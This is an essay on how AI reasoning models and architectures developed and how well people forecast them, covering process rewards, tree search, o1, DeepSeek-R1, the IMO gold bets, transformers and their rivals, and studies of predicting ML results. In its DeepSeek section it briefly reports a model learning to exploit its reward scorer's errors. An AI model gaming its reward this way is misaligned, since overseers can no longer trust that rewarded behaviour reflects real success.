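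Human labels are expensive, but later methods need fewer of them. Wang and colleagues (2023) had a model finish a solution several times from a given step, and scored the step by how often the final answer was correct. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a 2024 paper, scoring models trained only on the easier MATH problems were useful for evaluating solutions to the harder ones.

A second approach uses tree search, as DeepMind's Go programs do. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero look ahead along many lines of play, using one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who is winning. They then train both networks on what the search found. In 2023, Yao and colleagues tried a simple version with GPT-4, without training it further, on puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it wrote out a single line of reasoning and 74% when it could explore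 several partial solutions and drop the bad ones.

The third route was to train a model on its own correct solutions. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle. A model with 6 billion parameters trained this way answered common-sense questions about as well as one 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly. In 2023, a DeepMind team found that training a model on its own correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems worked better than training it on human-written ones, though too many rounds caused overfitting. Of the three routes, this was the closest to the method that later succeeded, but it discards failed attempts, whereas DeepSeek's formula also uses them to train the model.

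### What OpenAI showed and what it kept secret

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a promising project called Q* that could solve some school mathematics. In "The Q* hypothesis", Lambert (2023), who trains language models himself, used published research to make a well-informed guess at the method. He was "convinced that they are doing something powerful by searching over language steps", and suggested that OpenAI scored the branches of a search tree with a process reward model and then trained on the results. He also said that much had been published on such models but very little on using them in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 78.2%, for instance, came from choosing among finished solutions.

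OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports scores on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students with 15 problems per paper. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem.

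In its announcement, OpenAI said that o1 had learned to refine its chain of thought, or written reasoning, through large-scale reinforcement learning, but did not explain how it rewarded the model or whether it used search. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the rest included competitive advantage and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. One published figure may also have encouraged the wrong guess about how o1 worked, because o1 reached 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

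That autumn, Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, reviewed the literature and talked to experts. They set out four possible explanations of o1 without choosing a winner:

| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check: train on attempts that succeed | Very simple, with good past results | No evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself; wasteful search |
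| Step scores that guide each attempt | Guidance along the way helps | Perhaps not enough for planning |
| Search in the style of AlphaZero | Proven in games; can use more compute in training | Costly and complicated; OpenAI's remarks pointed elsewhere |
| Training on mistakes followed by corrections | Teaches correction and planning | Complex training; little evidence |

By December, Lambert had changed his mind. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he described o1 as producing one long chain of thought and blamed OpenAI's presentation for making people think it used search.

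### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published its model R1 on 20 January 2025 with a detailed paper, the most informative part of which concerns an experimental version called R1-Zero. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its existing 671-billion-parameter language model without first showing it worked examples. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer in the required format. For programming problems, a checker ran the code on test cases. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

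R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME with single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. (The first version of the paper gave 71.0%.) Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". This counts against the main objection in Rush and Ritter's table, because a method much like guess and check produced a model that corrected itself.

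The training probably strengthened these habits more than it created them. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues found similar self-correction in DeepSeek's model before any reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. To make R1's solutions easier to read, DeepSeek first trained it on a few thousand examples of clear reasoning. After that step alone, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, but further training brought the final R1 to 79.8%.

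The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, describes two failed attempts. One used a process reward model, which scores each step of reasoning. The team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step was right. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's errors, a problem known as reward hacking. Step scores helped choose among finished answers, as OpenAI had found, but in training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

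The other attempt used tree search. A Go player chooses from at most a few hundred moves, but a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the team limited how far each branch could grow. This limit sometimes trapped the search in poor solutions. The search also relied on a second network to judge unfinished solutions, and this network was hard to train well enough for the model to keep improving.

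DeepSeek gives no scores or model sizes for either attempt, so outsiders can't judge how thorough each one was. It also cautions that its failure "does not imply that these approaches are incapable of developing effective reasoning models".

Evidence in the same supplement supports that caution. DeepSeek first tried its successful method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The method worked only when the team moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. If DeepSeek had stopped after the small models, it might have listed final-answer rewards among its failures too.

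### Did the abandoned routes fail in principle?

Tree search and step scores had produced a good small model twelve days before R1 came out. In *rStar-Math*, Guan and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used them to generate training solutions for a 7-billion-parameter model, and again when the model answered questions. Its score on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0%, and it solved 53.3% of the AIME problems. But DeepSeek got a 7-billion-parameter model to 55.5% on AIME without search, by training it on solutions written by R1.

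Step scores can also make reinforcement learning faster. Cui and colleagues (2025) learned the scores from final answers, so they needed no separate labels for steps. They also updated the scorer throughout training, which makes it harder to exploit. Their model needed about 40% as many training steps as one trained on final answers alone to reach the same reward.

Both of these results used small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and gains on those models can be misleading. In 2025, another group trained one of the models with random rewards, and its MATH score still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Comparing two reward schemes on the same model is more reliable than comparing scores before and after training, but it doesn't show what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

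DeepSeek later went back to judging the reasoning. Checking only the final answer can reward a bad argument that reaches the right result, and it doesn't work for the many problems that ask for a proof. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), the company trained one model to find faults in proofs and used its grades as the reward for a second model that wrote proofs. This method relies on a learned judge of reasoning, which the R1 team had avoided because of reward hacking, but it grades whole proofs instead of scoring each step, the approach DeepSeek had abandoned.

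So at least some of the abandoned ideas work, but there is little evidence on how well they work at large scale, partly because so many researchers followed DeepSeek. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a researcher calls R1 "quite influential" and suggests that it shaped almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

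### How far people foresaw the method

The parts of the method were public long before o1. In 1992, Ronald Williams published a general rule for making rewarded outputs more likely. By early 2022, researchers at Google had shown that large language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. That summer, a team at Salesforce used automatic tests to reward a model that wrote code. Uesato and colleagues' comparison suggested that rewards for final answers might be enough, at least for getting answers right.

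But no one could tell from the parts alone how well they would work together in a large model. Experiments with small models gave modest gains or none, and each of the rival routes had an impressive published result. Even OpenAI seems to have found out by experiment. Rush and Ritter quote one of its researchers, who recalled an "Aha!" moment when reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning beat training on reasoning written by people.

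Lambert's 2023 guess is a fair test of what an informed outsider could foresee. He correctly predicted that OpenAI would use reinforcement learning on written reasoning, with a lot of compute, and that mathematics would be the first success. R1 suggests he was wrong about the specific parts of his forecast, search and step scores. He may have been less wrong about o1 itself, since OpenAI has never published o1's full training method.

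Several groups arrived at the method within months of one another. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, DeepSeek released a smaller preview of R1 in November 2024. That month, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published a version of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME, and its developers also used neither tree search nor process reward models. In *Emergency Pod*, Labenz cited both Chinese models as evidence that reinforcement learning works.

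These discoveries weren't fully independent, because OpenAI's success with reinforcement learning and long chains of thought had been public since September. The French aviators knew as much about the Wrights and still took years to catch up, whereas DeepSeek published a model as good as o1 in about four months. This suggests the method was easy to find for any team with a strong language model and a reason to try, even though few had singled it out beforehand.

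### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction about AI progress on which they disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where each country's best high-school students attempt six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) records that he put the chance of an AI built before the contest winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, as identified by a rule. He thought bronze or silver much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

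In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof is close to the design that people had expected. It writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line, and finds them with a search modelled on AlphaZero. It solved the problem that the fewest contestants solved, but failed on a different problem that counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule.

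General language models seemed well behind. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 contest, notes that the best of them could solve only two of six problems on a similar American exam. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), said that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access, and that the approach was not a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model. Both models solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule.

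There was some doubt about whether this settled the question, because the forecasts had started from a public challenge that required formal proofs and open-source code. Christiano also pointed out, in a comment preserved on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that "by the end of 2025" and "before the 2025 Olympiad" were different deadlines. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

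Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. Christiano had agreed in advance that this would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, since $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned only $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or 0.13 bits. For this single event, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Some other forecasts in early 2022 were better. One reader gave 30%, another thought that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and a prediction market on the question traded between 40% and 58% soon after it opened.

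The bet was about when an AI would win Olympiad gold, not which method it would use. Christiano wrote that he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, so readers could learn little from the result about "deep facts about intelligence". Readers who discussed the bet mostly imagined formal proofs and specialised solvers. One, who had served on the jury of a comparable contest, expected ordinary equation-solving programs to handle most of the geometry. The models that won gold in July 2025 were general language models trained with reinforcement learning. They also went beyond R1's method, because Olympiad solutions are proofs, and a program can't check a proof by comparing its final answer with a known one.

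The expected route also worked. Later that July, the start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved the same five problems with computer-checked proofs. Aristotle combines informal reasoning with a tree search over formal proof steps and a separate program for geometry. Someone who predicted in 2022 that formal proof and tree search would reach gold by the end of 2025 would have been right, as would someone who predicted that a general language model would do so.

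## The transformer and its rivals

GPT-3, Chinchilla and DeepSeek-R1 differ in size, data and training, but all three are transformers, as are most large language models released since. This is the most visible convergence in AI research, and it has lasted for years even though researchers have proposed dozens of replacements. Two researchers have publicly bet on whether it will last until 2027.

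### How attention works and what it costs

In a transformer, tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. It then converts the scores to weights and takes a weighted average of the values. Apart from a scaling constant, the output for token $t$ is

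$$o_t = \sum_j \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q_t \cdot k_i}}\, v_j$$

Google Research's *Transformer*, the 2017 post that announced the design, uses the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". Suppose, ignoring the other words, that the query for "bank" scores 3 with "river", 1 with "crossing" and 0 with "arrived". The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 84%, 11% and 4%. The new numbers for "bank" come mostly from "river", and later layers can treat the word as meaning a riverbank.

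Every token needs a score with every other token, so four tokens need 16 scores and eight need 64. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the comparisons. (A chatbot's network only compares each token with earlier ones, which roughly halves the total but doesn't change how it grows.)

Comparing tokens with one another adds little computation when texts are short. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion FLOP per token to apply its parameters, plus roughly 2.4 million FLOP for each earlier token it compares with the current one. At its limit of 2,048 tokens, the comparisons take under 2% of the computation. At a million tokens, they would take nearly seven times as much as everything else. The network also has to store the key and value of every earlier token while it generates text, so memory use grows with the length of the text.

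Part of the problem was the software, which usually stored the whole table of scores in memory. FlashAttention, a program from 2022, works through the table in blocks, gives exactly the same answer, and uses memory that grows only in proportion to the length of the input, as the podcast Latent Space explains. It still makes all the comparisons, but much faster.

### Designs that avoid the comparisons

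State-space models replace the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size. At each token, the network updates the memory $h$ and reads an output $y$ from it:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the new token's list of numbers, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are tables of numbers set in training. The work per token stays the same however long the text is. Older recurrent networks also had a fixed memory, but they applied a curved function to it at every step, so a chip had to finish one token before starting the next. These equations only multiply and add, so a chip can group the steps and do many at once. Interconnects' *State-space LLMs*, from December 2023, describes the aim as a recurrent memory that trains as efficiently as attention.

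A memory like this fades. If $A$ is 0.9, a token's influence drops to 0.5% of its original level after 50 more tokens, whether the token was a name or a comma. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, lets the update depend on the current token, so the network can learn to keep the name and drop the comma.

Linear attention gets to a similar place from the other direction. Without the exponential and the division, the attention formula can be rearranged:

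$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_t) = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^{\top}\Big) q_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The network keeps a single table $S_t$ in place of the individual keys and values. It adds $v_t k_t^{\top}$ to the table at each token, so this form of attention is also a recurrent network.

Both methods are limited by the length of their keys. If each key has 128 numbers, the table can hold at most 128 keys that don't interfere with one another, and a long document contains far more than 128 things worth looking up. In *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang (2023) explain that they began testing several attention-free designs after reports that some of them matched attention. In the accompanying paper, they and their colleagues found that these designs still predicted text less well than attention did, and that 82% of the gap came from worse recall of information given earlier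 in the text. On that task, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat an attention-free model with 1.4 billion.

Hybrid models use a few attention layers to look up exact details and layers that need less computation for the rest of the processing. If one layer in eight uses attention, the model makes an eighth as many comparisons as one that uses attention in every layer, but doubling the length of the text still quadruples the number of comparisons.

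Diffusion language models mainly address a different problem, which is that an ordinary model writes one token at a time and runs the whole network for each. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many on each pass. Most of these models use a transformer for each pass, so they still compare every pair of tokens. They save time only if they need far fewer passes than there are tokens.

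### What today's models use

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually describe the architecture in a technical report. Those published from late 2024 to early 2026 show a mixture of designs:

| Model | Date | How tokens exchange information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Attention in every layer, with compressed keys and values |
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Linear attention in seven layers of every eight |
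| Nemotron-H 8B (Nvidia) | Spring 2025 | Mamba in 24 layers, attention in 4 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | Much the same as DeepSeek-V3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Attention in every layer, with every other one limited to nearby tokens |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Attention in every layer |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Attention to about 2,000 tokens that a cheaper scoring step selects |
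| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February 2026 | Linear attention in three layers of every four |

All of them use attention somewhere, but by 2026 several developers, including one of the largest, had replaced most of their attention layers. Many of these models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the many small networks in a layer. This saves compute without changing the attention layers.

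Less is public about the closed models that lead most benchmarks. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 called it a "Transformer-style model" and gave no further details of its architecture, including the model's size. Google described Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer but did not say how its attention layers work. Anthropic's long reports on testing Claude don't describe its architecture. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the best closed models use attention in every layer or are hybrids like Qwen3.5.

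### The wager on 2027

By October 2022, Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist at the start-up MosaicML, and Sasha Rush of Cornell and Hugging Face had made a bet about transformers. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against him.

Rush had written a widely read line-by-line guide to the transformer. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that the design's value for translation had been obvious right away but that he didn't think he could have foreseen its importance across machine learning. His 2023 talk was inspired by what he called an "off-hand wager". In the abstract, MLSys' *Do we need Attention?*, he wrote that it was still an open question whether attention was central to the success of large language models.

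Forecasters have bet on the same proposition on Metaculus, where will_aldred and elifland posted it in May 2024, and on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money.

| Date | Site | Chance of a transformer-like winner | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 13 |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | 90% | 16 |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 126 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 19 |
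| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 129 |

Neither site is a good guide by itself. The 98% on Metaculus came from only 19 people, and a Manifold trader who is sure of the answer has little reason to tie up play money for months to push the price higher. But the gap between the two sites is wide, and much of it may come from the term "transformer-like". Traders on Manifold asked whether it covers hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba, and the market's description doesn't settle the question. One trader reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts and being told that the whole model is a transformer if the experts are.

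A rule for hybrids matters more, because a hybrid could plausibly lead the benchmarks. Nemotron-H keeps only four attention layers, but it also has 24 layers of a kind found in every transformer, which process each token separately. Counting both kinds of layer, most of its design comes from the transformer, yet it has dropped most of the attention that defines one. A separate market, Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, counts a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as a new architecture, provided the model also performs much better. The same hybrid could therefore win the wager for Frankle and count as a new architecture in the Manifold market. Even a model made entirely of linear attention layers is arguably transformer-like, since its formula is the attention formula without the exponential.

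Frankle is very likely to win. As of early October 2026, no model known to work without attention leads the main language benchmarks. For Rush to win clearly, one would have to appear and take the lead on most of them in under three months. He could also win if the leading closed models turned out to be hybrids and the two men agreed that hybrids don't count as "transformer-like", but the term most naturally includes them.

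His win would be real evidence of foresight, since he named a method and a date more than four years ahead. The evidence would be limited, though, because the wager is judged on benchmarks of answer quality and doesn't count the rivals' main advantage, which is speed and memory use on long texts. A more modest forecast by Dao, who created FlashAttention and co-invented Mamba, may prove the most accurate. In an interview published by Imbue (2024), he said that a design that copes better with long texts might in two to three years have a shot at "not replacing transformer but augmenting transformer in some settings". He was describing his own research plans, but the hybrids do roughly that.

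### Testing changes to the transformer

Many researchers have tried to improve the transformer instead of replacing it. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published changes in one set of Google software. Most of the networks had about 223 million parameters. The team trained each one on the same web text with the same settings, then tested it on language understanding, summaries and factual questions. For translation, it trained separate networks of each design on that task alone. Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement, although the papers that proposed them had reported gains. These are some of the results:

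| Design | Operations (trillions) | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 11.1 | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU (a different response curve for the units) | 11.1 | 3.53 | 1.789 |
| RMS norm (a simpler way to keep numbers in range) | 11.1 | 3.68 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer (a mixture of experts) | 11.7 | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 9.9 | 3.09 | 1.863 |
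| Dynamic convolution (no attention) | 11.8 | 2.65 | 2.047 |
| Universal Transformer (one layer applied repeatedly) | 40.0 | 0.88 | 2.053 |

Most of the changes that helped were small, added parameters or computation, or had been developed in the same Google software. The success of the last group suggests that a result can depend on who wrote the surrounding program. The team asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the new code, and the six who replied all said it was correct.

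Using the same settings for every design could have favoured the ordinary transformer, because its users had already found settings that worked well for it. To check this, the team tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer. An eighth of the way through training, the best of these had a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.40 for the original configuration and 2.182 for the ordinary transformer. This check covered one design out of more than 40, so the shared settings may still have put some of the others at a disadvantage.

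The 2021 results predicted well which changes developers would adopt. SwiGLU and RMS norm are now standard in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and mixtures of experts are common in the largest open-weight models. Researchers did not need theory to foresee this, because these changes helped a small network in a controlled test and still helped in networks more than a thousand times larger. Some later developers had probably read the paper, though, so its results may have influenced their choices.

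In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 changes, most of them newer. They trained networks with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the ordinary network three times from different random starts, and its average score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the ordinary network's 48.3%, six scored more than two below, and seven were too close to the ordinary network to distinguish from it.

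Nineteen tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 62% chance of producing at least one. Only two improvements remained after a correction for this. One was HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that keep numbers in range, but training broke down in all three attempts with 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, sets small attention weights to exactly zero and raised the score by about 0.9 points at both sizes.

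Some of the paper's results are more encouraging than its title suggests. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the ordinary network of that size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team trained that ordinary network only once, so an unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they were, but the smallest gain was over four times the standard deviation at 1.2 billion parameters. The smaller experiments were a decent guide to whether a change would help but a poor guide to which would help most. The best change at 3 billion parameters had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion, and Softpick, which had ranked first, fell to sixth.

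Loss was also a poor guide to benchmark performance for some designs. Sigmoid attention, which scores each token without making the weights add up to one, had a loss only 2.4% higher than the ordinary network's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower.

Two of the changes that failed had helped in much larger networks, according to their inventors. Their advantage may grow with compute, in which case small experiments would understate it. Zhao and colleagues also tested only variations on the transformer, leaving out rivals such as state-space models and linear attention.

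### Measuring the range of research

The best available measure of narrowing across the whole field covers topics, not architectures. Klinger and colleagues, who found that the range of AI topics stopped growing from 2017, used several measures. One of them, the Rao–Stirling index, combines how evenly papers are spread over topics with how different the topics are:

$$D = \sum_{i \ne j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

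Here $p_i$ is the share of papers on topic $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is small if they often occur in the same papers. If half of all papers are about photographs and half about video, with a distance of 0.2, the index is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. If the second half were about automated proof instead, with a distance of 0.9, the index would be 0.45, although the papers would still be split evenly between two topics.

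Companies accounted for about 10% of institutional participation in AI papers, ten times their share in the rest of the archive. Company papers as a whole covered a narrower range, but the evidence that individual companies were narrower is weaker. The team estimated in 18 ways how much narrower a company was than other organisations with the same number of papers, and 13 of the estimates were within two standard errors of zero. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, as well as leading universities such as MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

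A different measure shows narrowing within topics. Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, tracked which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020, and found that researchers on a given task increasingly relied on the same few. If everyone uses the same tests, designs that are good at something else will tend to look like failures. For example, a benchmark of short questions doesn't measure a state-space model's ability to process a million words with little compute.

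### Why the field converged

If the transformer's rivals were tested fairly and lost, the set of workable designs may be small. But if they lost because the available chips, software and money favoured the transformer, many other designs might work, and a change in circumstances could revive them. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the second possibility the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

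The transformer benefited from the chips of its time. In announcing it, Google Research (2017) noted that recurrent networks make poor use of graphics chips and Google's own AI chips, which "excel at parallel and not sequential processing". *Attention is All you Need* (2017), which introduced the design, reported better translations with significantly less training time. Faster training is an advantage for anyone who has to use existing chips, but it doesn't show that a recurrent design would do worse on a different kind of machine.

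Once most developers used transformers, each improvement to the surrounding tools increased the transformer's lead. Import AI (2024) points out that a faster version of FlashAttention helps most transformer-based systems at once, whereas the inventor of a new design has to write fast software from scratch. The shared program in the Tencent tests couldn't run the full version of hyper-connections, one of the changes that failed, so the team tested a simplified one. Funding may also favor transformers. On Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, one trader bet on the transformer because he would be surprised if a laboratory paid for a large training run on a new architecture.

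On the other side, the rivals' difficulty with recall would exist on any hardware, because a memory of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of details. That would explain why developers who replace most of their attention layers usually keep a few. The rivals have also had wealthy backers lately. Nvidia, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax have all paid for large hybrids, and Nvidia writes much of the software that AI chips run on.

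MiniMax's experience supports both explanations. It used linear attention in most layers of its early 2025 models, then went back to full attention for M2 that October. Its team said that the hybrid had seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks, but that larger models showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. It also said that immature software for linear attention made the theoretical savings hard to achieve. The same month, Moonshot reported that its hybrid, Kimi Linear, beat full attention under the same training recipe. Neither result is decisive, because each company was explaining its own design choice and the two used different kinds of linear attention.

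Comparing designs by both FLOP and hours of training can help separate the two explanations. If a design learns as much per FLOP as its rival but takes longer to train on today's chips, the hardware is what holds it back. Narang and colleagues provide part of this comparison. The Evolved Transformer needed 11% fewer operations than the ordinary transformer but ran 12% slower, as one would expect from the hardware lottery. But its loss was also higher, so speed wasn't its only problem. Dynamic convolution also ran slowly, and its loss was much higher even though it used slightly more operations than the ordinary transformer.

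A better experiment would train each rival at several sizes, with settings tuned for that design and software of similar quality, and compare the trends. A rival falling further behind as the networks grew would be good evidence against its design, but if it stayed level or caught up, the transformer's lead would owe more to circumstances. The largest sizes are the hardest to check, because the companies that can afford them rarely publish failed experiments. In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model* gave a 25% chance that a laboratory would train a state-space model with at least $10^{26}$ FLOP, about 300 times GPT-3's compute, by the end of the year. Without a run of that size, the absence of state-space models among the largest networks is weak evidence of how well they would perform at that scale.

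Researchers can also use rival designs where low energy use matters more than the best possible answers. According to Latent Space, the developers of RWKV, a recurrent design, did this in 2024 when they shipped a version to 1.5 billion Windows computers. They also modified a 32-billion-parameter Qwen transformer to use linear attention layers. Starting from a trained transformer is much cheaper than training from scratch, so small groups can test rivals at sizes they couldn't otherwise afford, though the new model still depends on what the original learned.

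A fall in the number of rivals to the transformer would be weak evidence that the range of workable designs is narrowing if researchers had stopped looking for rivals. One trader on Manifold gave up his bet against the transformer because he expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If he is right, the transformer could stay dominant for years without facing a serious new competitor.

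## Experiments that test who can predict machine-learning results

The wager on the transformer will take more than four years to produce a single result. Ordinary experiments produce results much faster, and thousands of papers a year report that one method beat another. Since 2025 several teams have used such results to test how well experts and language models can predict them. The teams describe an experiment, withhold the outcome, and ask for a prediction.

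### Twenty-five experts and a trained model

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared experts and a model on the same questions. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The right answer is the idea that did better on more benchmarks. Both ideas come from the same paper's results, because differences in experimental settings could affect a comparison across papers.

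The model was GPT-4.1, which the team trained further on 6,000 pairs with known winners and connected to a program that finds and summarises earlier papers. At least one idea in every test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, so the model couldn't have memorised the result. The experts were 25 language researchers who had published an average of 19 papers each. They worked in groups of five, one group per topic, and judged 45 pairs in all. Each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair, and the majority vote counted as the group's answer.

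| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, majority of five | 45 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% | – |
| Trained model | 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
| Trained model, full test set | 1,585 | 77% | 75–79% |
| Trained model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 47–78% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of pairs and show roughly how much luck could have affected each score. On the 45 shared pairs, the experts got 22 right and the model got 29, and their intervals overlap widely. Comparing them only on the pairs where they disagreed is a better test. If their errors were unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 23 pairs, with the model right on 15 and the experts on 8. Two equally good forecasters would split 23 disagreements at least that unevenly about one time in five. The result is therefore decent evidence that the experts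 found these questions very hard, but only weak evidence that the model was better at them.

The best experts' 60% score is not evidence of skill. Wen and colleagues picked the best of five people on each topic by their scores on these same pairs, of which there were only about nine per topic. If all five had guessed by tossing coins, the top scorers would have averaged 69%.

A majority vote should help if each person does better than chance and their errors are independent. The majority of five experts who are each right 60% of the time would be right 68% of the time. These experts each agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time on average, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins, so most of them were probably close to guessing.

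The scoring rule was stricter for the model than for the experts. The model judged each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and failed the question if its answer changed. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, while one that picked an idea at random and stuck to it would score 50%. Wen and colleagues describe models without the extra training as no better than random guessing, and GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. But if GPT-4.1 changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it was right on about 65% of the rest, so its predictions may have been better than that score suggests.

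The model's score of 77% on the full test set is much more precise, but experts did not attempt the full set. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs that experts attempted a challenging subset, and the model also did worse on them, so experts might have scored higher on the rest.

The trained model outputs its choices without explanations, so it is hard to tell what it learned. When the team added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, accuracy did not drop notably. The team also tested 289 other features, such as how specialised an idea was. The model's accuracy averaged 81.3% when a feature favoured the winning idea and 68.5% when it favoured the losing one, so the model probably used some superficial clues but didn't depend on them entirely.

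The test on unpublished ideas is the closest to real forecasting, because nobody had selected those ideas for having worked. Researchers had spent about 103 hours carrying out each one. But the test had only 33 pairs, so the model could have gotten its score by guessing.

### Experts in other fields

Experts can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, in which a company shows visitors two versions of a web page and measures which does better. They predicted 50 results and were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24. If $n$ judges have opinions with correlation $\rho$, their combined view carries about as much information as

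$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

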